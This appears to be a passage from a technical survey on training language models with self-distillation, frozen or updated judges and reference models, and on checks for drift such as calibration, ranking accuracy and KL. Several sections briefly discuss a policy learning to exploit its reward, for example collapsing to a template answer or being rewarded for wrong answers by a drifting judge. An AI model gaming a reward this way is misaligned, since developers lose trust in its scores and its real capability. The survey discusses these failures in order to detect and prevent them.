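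These results come from policies not trained on the task, which answered only 2.5% and 1.0% of the problems correctly and had not learned the template. The measure also matches tokens by position. It compares the teacher's prediction after the policy's first ten tokens with the eleventh token of the gold solution, even if the policy's text is worded differently.

Suppose the gold solution is "340 + 68 = 408" and the policy writes "So 340 + 68 = 408". After "So", the teacher predicts "340", which counts as wrong because the second gold token is "+". Every later prediction is also one place off, so the teacher scores one out of five, although all its predictions are sensible and the policy's response is correct.

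Yang and colleagues recognise this mismatch in a different training method, which teaches the policy to produce the gold token for each position after the policy's own prefix. They point out that the gold token may no longer fit the text. When they added this loss to Qwen3-4B's training, its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems fell from 72.9% to 3.3%. Their measure of the teacher also relies on comparison with the gold token at each position, so it penalises sensible continuations of a response worded differently from the gold one.

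They also replaced a growing share of the gold prefix with random tokens, and the 4-billion-parameter teacher's accuracy fell steadily from 80.4% to 3.8%. Replacing tokens doesn't shift the later ones, so the decline shows that a damaged prefix can itself harm the teacher's predictions. But random tokens do far more damage than fluent text in different words. The policy's real responses scored only slightly higher than complete noise, probably in large part because their positions were misaligned.

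A later test avoids some of these problems. After 50 steps of training with their own method, the researchers collected 200 responses from Qwen3-4B and scored the teacher only on what came after each response first differed from the gold solution. The teacher's accuracy was 20.5% when the first difference came about a fifth of the way through the response and 82.7% when it came in the last tenth. An early difference may still shift everything after it, and the few tokens left after a late one may be easy to predict. The 82.7% is even higher than the teacher's accuracy on undamaged prefixes.

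Training results test more directly whether the teacher is useful. Self-distillation alone raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on SimpleMath from 3.8% to 23.2%, so the teacher's predictions carried some useful information despite the 6.5% match. Supervised fine-tuning reached 56.4% on SimpleMath but cut accuracy on AIME 2024 to 38.3%, while self-distillation left it at 71.3%.

Yang and colleagues' method combines the two. It keeps the teacher's predictions on the policy's text and adds a supervised loss on the gold solution, predicting each gold token from the gold tokens before it. The supervised loss gets more weight the more the policy's response differs from the gold solution. With this method, Qwen3-4B reached 62.4% on SimpleMath and kept 68.0% on AIME 2024. On SimpleMath, the combined method scored within 1.5 points of fine-tuning for the 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter models, so its clearest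 advantage is that the model forgets less.

### Letting the teacher finish the response

It is better to test whether the teacher can still reach the right answer than whether it reproduces a particular wording. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation*, did this on four sets of mathematics problems. They cut off Qwen3 policies' responses at different lengths, let the teacher write the rest with its extra information, and checked the final answers. As the teacher took over later, its accuracy fell markedly on responses that the policy had originally got wrong, but stayed level or improved on those the policy had got right. The paper presents these results as curves, without exact values.

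Part of the gap is unavoidable, because a long prefix may already contain the response's final answer, right or wrong. But the teacher also had privileged information, typically a reference solution, which it could often have used to correct the response. The decline suggests that a long mistaken prefix can affect the teacher's predictions more than that information does. This fits Talaei and colleagues' earlier observation that a teacher given the student's prefixes makes much the same predictions as the student.

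Some of the teacher's predictions can be useful even when the completion fails. In the multiplication problem, the teacher predicts the correct number after "340 +", even if it predicts "398" once the policy has written "58". Its most useful prediction may come just before the first mistake, and its later predictions may be less reliable.

Wang and colleagues therefore train on the whole of each correct response but only the opening part of each incorrect one. To choose the cutoff, they average the teacher's entropy from the start up to each position, separately for correct and incorrect responses. The two curves nearly overlap at first, and the cutoff is the last position where they cross. After that, the teacher is less certain on incorrect responses. The same cutoff applies to every incorrect response, so training still includes text after an early mistake and excludes some sound reasoning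 before a late one.

They also change the direction of the divergence. If r is the teacher's probability for a token divided by the policy's, forward KL, the version used above, acts like an advantage of r − 1, and reverse KL acts like an advantage of log r. The numbers from the worked token give

| Token | Policy | Teacher | Forward KL: r − 1 | Reverse KL: log r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 2.17 | 1.15 |
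| 58 | 0.60 | 0.03 | −0.95 | −3.00 |

The advantage under forward KL can't fall below −1, so Wang and colleagues use it on correct responses to avoid punishing reasoning that worked. They use reverse KL on incorrect responses, where it penalises tokens more heavily when the teacher gives them low probability. The heavier penalty helps only if the teacher is right. If the policy's error has led the teacher to make the same error, reverse KL can strongly discourage the token that would correct it.

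### A confident teacher can still produce a large loss

Low entropy means that the teacher is certain, but it doesn't mean that the policy agrees. This matters for a bound in Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation*. In their system, some processors write responses while others train the policy, so the responses may be several updates old. To limit the error this causes, they bound the loss at each position by the teacher's entropy H:

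KL(p_T ‖ p_S) ≤ ½ B (e^B − 1) (1 − e^−H)

B limits how far the teacher and the policy can disagree. The smallest B that works at one position is the gap between the largest and smallest values, across all tokens, of the teacher's logit minus the policy's.

Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, and the teacher gives the first a probability of 0.99 while the policy gives it 0.01. The teacher's entropy is only 0.056, but the loss is 4.5. B is 9.2 here, which makes the bound about 2,450, so it holds but is too loose to be useful. If B were 1, the same entropy would limit the loss to 0.047, but the policy would then have to give the first token at least 0.97, so it would already agree with the teacher.

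Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the constant can be large and that sharing weights doesn't keep B small. The extra information is supposed to change the teacher's predictions, and B is largest where it changes them most.

Their method multiplies each token's loss by e^(−0.1H), where H is the teacher's entropy, before normalisation. A token where the teacher's entropy is 1 gets about 90% of the weight of one where it is zero, and a token where the teacher is certain but wrong gets full weight. Entropy weighting raised average accuracy on three sets of competition problems by 0.7 to 1.3 points across three model sizes. The researchers chose the factor of 0.1 using evaluation results from the smallest model, so the gain for that model is less convincing.

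A second safeguard caps how much each token in the vocabulary can add to the loss at one position, at 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the model. In the worked example, "68" contributes 0.95 × log(0.95/0.30), or 1.10. Taken literally, the formula replaces this with the cap, a constant with zero gradient, so the update no longer raises the probability of "68". When the teacher gives a token 0.95, a cap of 0.05 removes that token's gradient whenever the policy gives it less than about 0.90. The cap limits the damage when the teacher is confidently wrong, but it also removes some of the largest corrections when the teacher is right.

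### Frozen, lagged and current teachers

The teacher can keep the initial weights, use the policy's current weights or use a copy that lags behind the policy. Shenfeld and colleagues tried all three. Training with the frozen teacher was stable but gave weaker results, which they attribute to the teacher not reflecting what the policy had learned. Using the current policy made training severely unstable, because small random changes in the policy also changed its target. The lagged copy gave the best final performance.

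After every training step, the lagged copy's weights moved 1%, 2% or 5% of the way toward the policy's. At 5%, the copy takes 14 updates to move halfway to a lasting change in the policy, compared with 69 at 1%.

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found the opposite when they trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on competition mathematics. A copy updated at 5% shortened the policy's responses more sharply than a frozen teacher did and lowered its performance further. But training with the frozen teacher also reduced accuracy, by about 40% on AIME 2024 and 15% on AMC 2023, another competition set, when the teacher's prompt included full solutions.

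The teacher's confident style seems to be part of the cause. On 100 problems of moderate difficulty, the model without a solution wrote 13,054 tokens on average, used 182.5 words of doubt such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps", and solved 30%. With a full solution in its prompt, it wrote 1,873 tokens, used 8.8 such words and solved 98%. The teacher has less need to express doubt because its prompt contains the solution. If the policy copies this style, it may stop checking its work on new problems, which come without a solution.

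Kim and colleagues found that the teacher's and the policy's predictions diverged unusually sharply on these words. For one form of "Hmm", the divergence was 6.8 times the average for frequent tokens. To test whether losing such words is harmful, they penalised ten of them during ordinary GRPO training. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with self-distillation. Part of the difference may be because the model could still express doubt using words that weren't penalised.

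Kim and colleagues suggest that updating the teacher makes this worse through a feedback loop. As a simple model, suppose the solution in the teacher's prompt halves the odds of writing "Wait" at some position, whatever the teacher's weights, and the policy learns to match the teacher exactly. If the policy starts with a 20% probability of writing "Wait", a frozen teacher lowers it to 11% and no further. If the teacher's weights are then replaced with the policy's, the teacher's target falls to 6%, and after another update to 3%.

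The same process can help when the extra information improves the policy. If a demonstration multiplies the odds of the right tool call by nine, a frozen teacher raises the policy's probability of making that call from 40% to 86%. A teacher that is updated once to match the policy can raise it to 98%. In this model, updating the teacher amplifies any change the extra information causes, which could reconcile the two results. The model assumes that the information's effect never weakens, but a demonstration may add little once the policy has learned what it contains.

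### Which differences could explain the conflict?

The two experiments differed in many ways. Shenfeld and colleagues don't say which task they used to compare teachers, so the table covers all their main tasks.

| | Shenfeld and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Better teacher | Lagged copy | Frozen |
| Model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
| Training tasks | Chemistry, tool calls, medical questions, recent events | About 14,000 competition problems |
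| Extra information | Demonstration, or article and answer | Correct solution with its reasoning |
| Longest response in training | 1,024 or 2,048 tokens | 20,480 tokens |
| Update rate of lagged copy | 1%, 2% or 5% | 5% |
| Learning rate | 0.000005 to 0.00005 | 0.00001 |

Both groups compare teachers using curves, without giving exact values. The update rate is unlikely to be the main explanation, because both groups tried 5%. Their learning rates also overlap. When Kim and colleagues cut their learning rate to a tenth, performance declined more slowly, but the policy ended up reasoning in the same way.

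The task is a more likely explanation. Kim and colleagues built on SDPO, a self-distillation method that normally uses a lagged teacher with a 5% update rate. They report that in SDPO's original experiments on chemistry questions, performance improved quickly while responses became shorter. Shenfeld and colleagues took their chemistry questions from the same collection. The questions fall into only six main types, which appear in both training and testing, so a policy can learn a short, reliable procedure for each. Competition problems vary much more, and a policy may need to try a method, express doubt about it and start again.

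Kim and colleagues also varied the number of mathematics problems used to train Qwen3-8B with its long-reasoning mode turned off. With 128 problems or fewer, self-distillation quickly reached high training scores, with responses up to eight times shorter, but performance on unseen competition problems dropped more than with larger training sets. Success on a narrow task can therefore accompany damage elsewhere. Shenfeld and colleagues found little damage on six general tests, but none of those tests requires long mathematical reasoning.

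The starting model may matter too. Models trained for long reasoning express a lot of doubt, so they have more of it to lose. But Shenfeld and colleagues also trained such a model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, on medical questions. Its accuracy rose from 31.2% to 43.7%, while its average response shrank only from 4,612 to 4,180 tokens. The demonstrations in that experiment contained no detailed reasoning. When Kim and colleagues removed the reasoning from the solutions in the teacher's prompt, their policy also deteriorated less. The amount of information given to the teacher may matter as much as the starting model. Neither group compared frozen and lagged teachers on both kinds of task with the same model and the same type of extra information, so we can't separate these explanations.

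Self-distillation with a frozen teacher could look successful in a short training run even if performance would later decline. Wu and colleagues report that it reached 77.8% on AIME 2024 with Qwen3-8B, while other work reports 75.8% for the model before this training. In this version, the teacher uses the model's long-reasoning mode and the policy does not, so the teacher may encourage longer reasoning. When Kim and colleagues tried this arrangement with Qwen3-1.7B, performance improved at first and then steadily deteriorated.

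### Keeping the weights and changing the prompt

A developer can also freeze the teacher's weights and update the information in its prompt. *B-OPSD* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the solution in that prompt with a brief of up to 700 tokens that a model writes from the question alone. The brief describes relevant principles, a possible approach and likely mistakes, but the instructions forbid a complete solution or final answer. In one version, the initial model writes all the briefs before training. In another, the latest saved copy of the policy writes them, with a new copy saved every 25 updates.

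The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on three sets of competition problems.

| Teacher's extra information | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 40.9 | 63.0 | 65.5 |
| Brief from the initial model | 41.9 | 63.6 | 66.1 |
| Brief from a recent policy | 42.9 | 64.3 | 66.8 |

Updated briefs could give the teacher some of what the policy has learned while keeping the initial model's style of reasoning, whereas a lagged copy of the policy takes on changes in both knowledge and style. The advantage of briefs over full solutions also fits Kim and colleagues' finding that a teacher with less information can do less harm.

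The gains are small, though. With updated briefs, the smallest model's lead of 1.1 points on AIME 2024 amounts to four more correct answers out of 360 (30 problems with 12 attempts each). Xu and colleagues also report the best of four checkpoints for each benchmark, which tends to inflate scores and could hide a decline later in the 100-update run. They don't check the briefs for errors, so an updated brief can pass the policy's mistakes to the frozen teacher.

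## Detecting drift and deciding when to update the reference

Updating a judge can give it what the policy has learned, but can also give it the policy's mistakes. Before updating it, a developer needs to know whether the frozen judge still works on the text the policy now writes.

The policy's KL divergence from the reference model is the easiest signal to monitor, because computing it takes only the two models' log-probabilities. Other checks need a small set of problems with gold answers. At regular intervals, the policy answers these problems, the judge scores its responses, and the developer compares the scores with the gold answers. This gives the judge's ECE, the gap between average reward and accuracy, and the ranking accuracy, which is the share of right-wrong response pairs in which the right response scores higher.

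Suppose the policy answers 200 problems with an average reward of 0.70 and an accuracy of 60%, a gap of 0.10. If the judge is roughly calibrated, a sample of this size measures the gap to within about 0.07, so this gap is probably real. Detecting a gap of 0.03 would take about 1,000 problems.

A gap does not always matter. If the judge adds 0.1 to every response's score, GRPO removes the error when it subtracts the group's mean reward. A useless judge can also have a gap of zero, for example by giving every response a score equal to the policy's accuracy. For GRPO, the most informative check is how accurately the judge ranks responses to the same problem. When pairs come from different problems, a judge can do well just by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones.

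### What KL divergence leaves out

As the multiplication example showed, KL does not measure correctness. If the reference model gives the right answer 10% of the time and a particular wrong answer 10% of the time, a policy that always gives the right answer has the same divergence from the reference, 2.3 nats, as a policy that always gives that wrong answer.

A small divergence, like the one Wu and colleagues reported for their grader, doesn't guarantee that the judge still works. But a sudden change is a good reason to label some outputs, since the divergence jumped when Shafayat and colleagues' policy collapsed.

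### Why old outputs are a poor substitute for new ones

To reduce labelling, a developer might reuse labelled outputs from the reference model. Weighting each output by w, the ratio of the policy's probability for it to the reference model's, gives an estimate of the policy's accuracy. This method, called importance sampling, works only if the sample contains enough outputs of the kind the policy now produces.

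Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the required number is roughly e^L, where L is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. At 10 nats, that is about 22,000 outputs. If a developer has n = e^(L+t) outputs, with t at least zero, the average error in the estimated accuracy is at most

e^(−t/4) + 2 √( P_π( log w > L + t/2 ) )

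With far fewer than e^L outputs, the estimate usually fails. The weights should average 1, but their average is likely to be much lower because the sample lacks the rare outputs with large weights.

Suppose the policy always writes a kind of response that the reference model writes once in 22,000 attempts. The divergence is 10 nats. A sample of 22,000 reference outputs contains one such response on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. Measuring the policy's accuracy to within 10 points takes about 100 of these responses, or 2.2 million reference outputs. The developer could get the same precision by labelling 100 new outputs from the policy.

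L is the divergence for a whole response. An average of only 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens.

The e^L rule also assumes that log w stays close to its average over the policy's outputs. Suppose the policy behaves like the reference model, except that 10% of the time it writes something the reference model writes once in a million attempts. The divergence is only 1.06 nats, so the rule gives a sample size of about three, but three outputs from the reference model would almost certainly miss the new behaviour. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) instead uses the chi-squared divergence when it is finite, which here is about 10,000. As *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes, e^L is at most the chi-squared divergence plus one, but it can be smaller by any factor. The standard error of the average weight is √(χ²/n), so reducing it to 0.1 here takes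 about a million outputs.

In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on a fixed pool of responses and tracked the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w compares the policy with the model that generated the pool. By update 160, the effective sample size was below 0.1% of each block of 2,048 responses, so one or two responses carried nearly all the weight. Training on the pool still improved accuracy until update 240, which shows that old outputs can help training even when they can no longer be used to estimate the policy's accuracy.

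### Checking a judge on 25,600 new outputs

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, checked a frozen judge on every output the policy wrote during training. The judge is a model of about 27 billion parameters with an extra output layer. It processes a problem and a response, then gives a probability p that the final answer is correct. The researchers present the options "correct" and "incorrect" in both orders and average the results, because the order can affect the probability. They then adjust p with two fitted numbers:

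reward = σ( 1.036 · log(p/(1−p)) − 0.556 )

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts the result back into a probability, so 0.80 becomes 0.71. The researchers fitted the two numbers to 1,024 labelled responses from four other models and kept them fixed during training.

The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, trained with GRPO for 100 steps and generated 256 responses per step. The training code compared all 25,600 responses with the gold answers but did not use the results in the reward. A second run used a comparison judge with the same 27-billion-parameter base model, prompt and fitting procedure. This judge took its probabilities from the model's predictions for the option letters, without the extra layer.

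| Measured on the policy's outputs | Judge with extra layer | Comparison judge |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Ranking accuracy, all pairs | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Average reward minus accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Scores the only right response of eight highest | 59.3% | 52.3% |

With the first judge, the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the gap between them stayed nearly constant. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when training with gold answers and 72.8% with random rewards.

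The table also shows why ranking accuracy over all pairs can be misleading. The accuracy was 0.956, but when only one of eight responses to a problem was right, a wrong response got the highest reward about 41% of the time.

The difference in ECE probably affected training less than one would expect from its size, because much of each judge's ECE comes from a general tendency to score too low, and GRPO cancels any part of this error that is the same for all responses to a problem. The comparison judge's policy reached 75.5% on MATH-500, and the difference between the two policies was not statistically significant.

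Calibration was worse on hard problems. In a separate run of 50 steps, Agnihotri and Kapoor used only the 1,758 problems that the initial policy had solved at most three times in eight attempts. On average, the judge put the probability that a response was right at 0.28, but only 17% were right. It accepted 9% to 10% of wrong answers throughout, which suggests that the overconfidence came from the choice of problems, not from drift. Developers therefore need to check the judge separately on easy and hard problems.

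The successful run lasted 100 steps, or 57% of one pass through the training problems, while some of the label-free methods in earlier sections collapsed only after several hundred steps. The researchers did one run per judge, all on mathematics. The judge in the successful run was a separate model about 16 times the size of the policy, and they calibrated it with labelled data. The result doesn't show that a frozen copy of the starting policy would remain as reliable.

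### Adding labels where the judge is most optimistic

If the gap grows but the judge still ranks responses to the same problem well, refitting its scale may be enough. Agnihotri and Kapoor found that 100 new labels reduced their judge's ECE on programming problems from 0.142 to 0.090. But a judge that ranks wrong responses above right ones needs new information.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, supply that information through the judge's prompt. They train a policy to propose changes to the way other language models are trained. Testing one proposal requires a full training run, which can take 45 GPU-hours, so a frozen model, GPT-6 Sol, predicts the benefit of each proposal from the results of earlier experiments. The procedure is:

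1. Put the results of 100 real experiments in the judge's prompt.
2. Train the policy for a while, using the judge's predictions as rewards.
3. Collect the policy's current proposals, leave out any already tested, and run real experiments on those with the highest predicted benefit.
4. Add the results to the judge's prompt and resume training.

In the main run, Lin and colleagues added results after steps 16, 40 and 64, bringing the total to 200 experiments by step 96. For their analysis of the judge, they continued to step 128 with one more round of experiments.

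Without new results, the judge's ranking accuracy on proposals for the same task fell from 0.72 at step 16 to 0.37 at step 128, which is below chance (0.5). With new results, it was still 0.61 at step 128. These figures come from different policies, which wrote different proposals. For a more direct comparison, Lin and colleagues scored the same proposals at step 96 twice. The ranking accuracy was 0.46 with the original records and 0.61 with the updated ones.

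In one case, the judge predicted a normalised gain of 0.7 to 1.25 from changing the optimiser for one family of models, but the real result was −1.46. With fixed records, this change's share of the policy's training proposals for that family rose from 30% to 79% by step 64. Adding the real result to the records reduced the share to 8%.

Choosing the highest-rated proposals worked better than choosing at random. For autoregressive models, which generate text one token at a time, the trained policy's proposals improved the loss by an average of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte. When Lin and colleagues tested the same number of randomly chosen proposals, the improvement was 10.8. A third policy, whose judge started with 100 extra random records and was never updated, improved the loss by 14.8. New labels on the policy's current outputs are therefore not automatically better than old ones,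 though the experiment does not show how much these results would vary between training runs.

Labeling highly rated outputs helps correct a judge but gives a biased estimate of its average error. If all outputs are equally good and the judge's errors are random and normally distributed, the top 10% will score 1.75 standard deviations too high on average. To measure the average error, a developer should also label a random sample.

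### Replacing the reference model

A developer can also replace the reference model with a copy of the current policy. Zhang and Zhang do this every 160 updates in Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization (GGPO). The method relies on what Tang and colleagues call generation consistency, the equality of the adjusted rewards R = r − β log(π/π_ref) under the optimal policy. For a group of m responses, it minimises

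β log( (1/m) Σ_i e^(R_i/β) ) − (1/m) Σ_i R_i

which is zero only when all the adjusted rewards in the group are equal. Replacing the reference model resets every log-ratio to zero, and training continues from there.

Zhang and Zhang compared this with GRPO and AGRO, Tang and colleagues' own method. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent, after 8,000 updates with β = 0.01. The result for each method's default setting is an average over three runs, and the other results come from single runs.

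| Method | Fixed reference | Replaced every 320 updates | Replaced every 160 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.6 (default) | 42.5 | 42.4 |
| AGRO | 41.5 | 43.9 | 45.1 (default) |
| GGPO | 33.0 | 45.0 | 46.6 (default) |

GGPO's large gain may come from how it weights responses. Among right responses to the same problem, the weight is inversely proportional to w. If the log-ratios of two right responses differ by 5 nats, one gets about 150 times the weight of the other. Differences this large can build up over a long response, and replacing the reference model removes them. The formula for the optimal policy does not explain the gain. At β = 0.01, one exact update multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^100, so even a fixed reference model allows almost any improvement.

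The rewards in these experiments came from gold answers, so replacing the reference model never made a wrong answer more rewarding. When the reward depends on a vote or on the reference model's confidence, replacement can amplify a mistake. Suppose β is 1, the reference model gives a certain answer 10% of the time, and the policy receives a reward of 1 for that answer and 0 for any other. Each exact update multiplies the answer's odds by e. If the current policy replaces the reference model before each new update, the answer's probability rises from 10% to 23%, then 45%, then 69%, whether or not the answer is right. The three updates together have the same effect as one update from the original reference model with β = 1/3.

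Once the reference model has been replaced, the KL divergence from the latest reference no longer shows how far the policy has moved from the original model. After the third update, the divergence is only 0.12 nats from the latest reference but 1.00 from the original. Adding up the three separate divergences gives only 0.31, which also understates the total. A developer who replaces the reference model should therefore keep the original to measure total drift. It also makes sense to check the policy on labelled problems before each replacement, because if the policy has learned to exploit the reward, the new reference will contain the same exploit.

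Using a lagged copy of the policy as the reference replaces the reference gradually, and results with lagged teachers conflict, as the previous section showed. Comparing the policy with such a copy can also miss steady drift. If each update moves the copy's weights 1% of the way towards the policy's, and the policy's weights keep moving at a constant rate, the copy settles about 99 updates behind. The distance between them then stops growing, even though the policy keeps moving away from the original model.

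### Staying close to both the initial and the current policy

Penalising drift from two models at once can limit the total while still allowing gradual improvement. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, maximise

E_π[A] − β [ α KL(π ‖ π_0) + (1 − α) KL(π ‖ π_t) ]

where A is the advantage, π_0 the initial policy, π_t the current policy before the update, and α a weight between 0 and 1. They prove that this is equivalent to using a single reference model proportional to π_0^α · π_t^(1−α), which is an average of the two models' log-probabilities.

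With this reference model in the formula for the optimal policy, we can calculate the limit on drift. Suppose again that one answer earns 1 and all others 0, and let ℓ_t be the logarithm of that answer's odds after t exact updates. Then

ℓ_{t+1} = α ℓ_0 + (1 − α) ℓ_t + 1/β

and for any α above zero, the log-odds approach ℓ_0 + 1/(αβ). However many updates follow, the answer's odds never rise by more than a factor of e^(1/(αβ)). The table shows the probability of an answer that starts at 10%, with β = 1.

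| Reference | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy only (α = 1) | 23% | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| Both, with equal weight (α = 0.5) | 23% | 33% | 39% | 45% |
| Current policy only (α = 0) | 23% | 45% | 69% | 100% |

The limit depends on the product of α and β, so a small α offers little protection. With α = 0.1, the answer could eventually reach 99.96%.

In practice, He, Qu and colleagues train the policy to imitate its own responses, weighting each one by (π_0/π_t)^α · e^(A/β). If the current policy π_t is four times as likely to write a response as the initial policy π_0, and α is 0.5, the first factor is 0.5. If the advantage A is 0.5 and β is 1, the second factor is about 1.65, and the total weight is about 0.82.

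The researchers also added the two penalties to PPO and tested it on 1,000 requests for help. A separate language model preferred responses from the standard PPO policy to those from the initial policy 80.9% of the time. With both penalties, the figure was 88.4%, or 90.4% when they also kept PPO's usual limit on each update. The policies with two penalties also got higher rewards at the same KL divergence from the initial model, so the gain did not come only from allowing more drift. These experiments used a separate reward model, so they do not show whether the two penalties would prevent collapse when a reference model supplies the reward.

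### Anchoring the rate of a behaviour

Sometimes a developer cares about one behaviour and wants to leave the rest of the text free to change. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, train models to ignore hints that favour a wrong answer. The policy responds to each question many times with the hint in the prompt and many times without it. The training code measures how often the responses choose the hinted answer in each case, then rewards responses that bring the rate with the hint closer to the rate without it.

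The second rate is a moving target, because it comes from the policy in training. If the policy chose the hinted answer 40% of the time with or without the hint, the two rates would match perfectly. Imran and colleagues therefore propose an optional anchor that stores the initial rate p⁽⁰⁾ for each prompt without a hint and gives each response to that prompt the reward

−(p − p⁽⁰⁾)(T − p)

where p is the current rate and T is 1 if the response chooses the hinted answer and 0 otherwise. If the rate has drifted from 5% to 15%, choosing the hinted answer earns −0.085 and avoiding it earns 0.015.

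Imran and colleagues left the anchor off in all their experiments. They considered it unnecessary because they picked the hinted answer at random from the wrong options, and the prompt without the hint gives no clue about which one it is. The target could then move only if the policy's answers changed in general, for example by becoming more accurate. Accuracy rose slightly, though not significantly, which would lower the target a little. Training also included a KL penalty against a fixed reference model.

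The same idea could help to detect or resist a template answer. If the reference model answers 1 on 3% of problems, a developer could store that rate and penalise the policy as its own rate rises above it. The penalty would have to start early, because it vanishes once the policy always answers 1. At a rate of 50%, the anchor gives −0.235 to an answer of 1 and 0.235 to any other answer, but at 100% the factor T − p is zero for every response, so the anchor provides no signal for the policy to recover. A developer could still detect the problem by comparing the policy's rate with the stored one.
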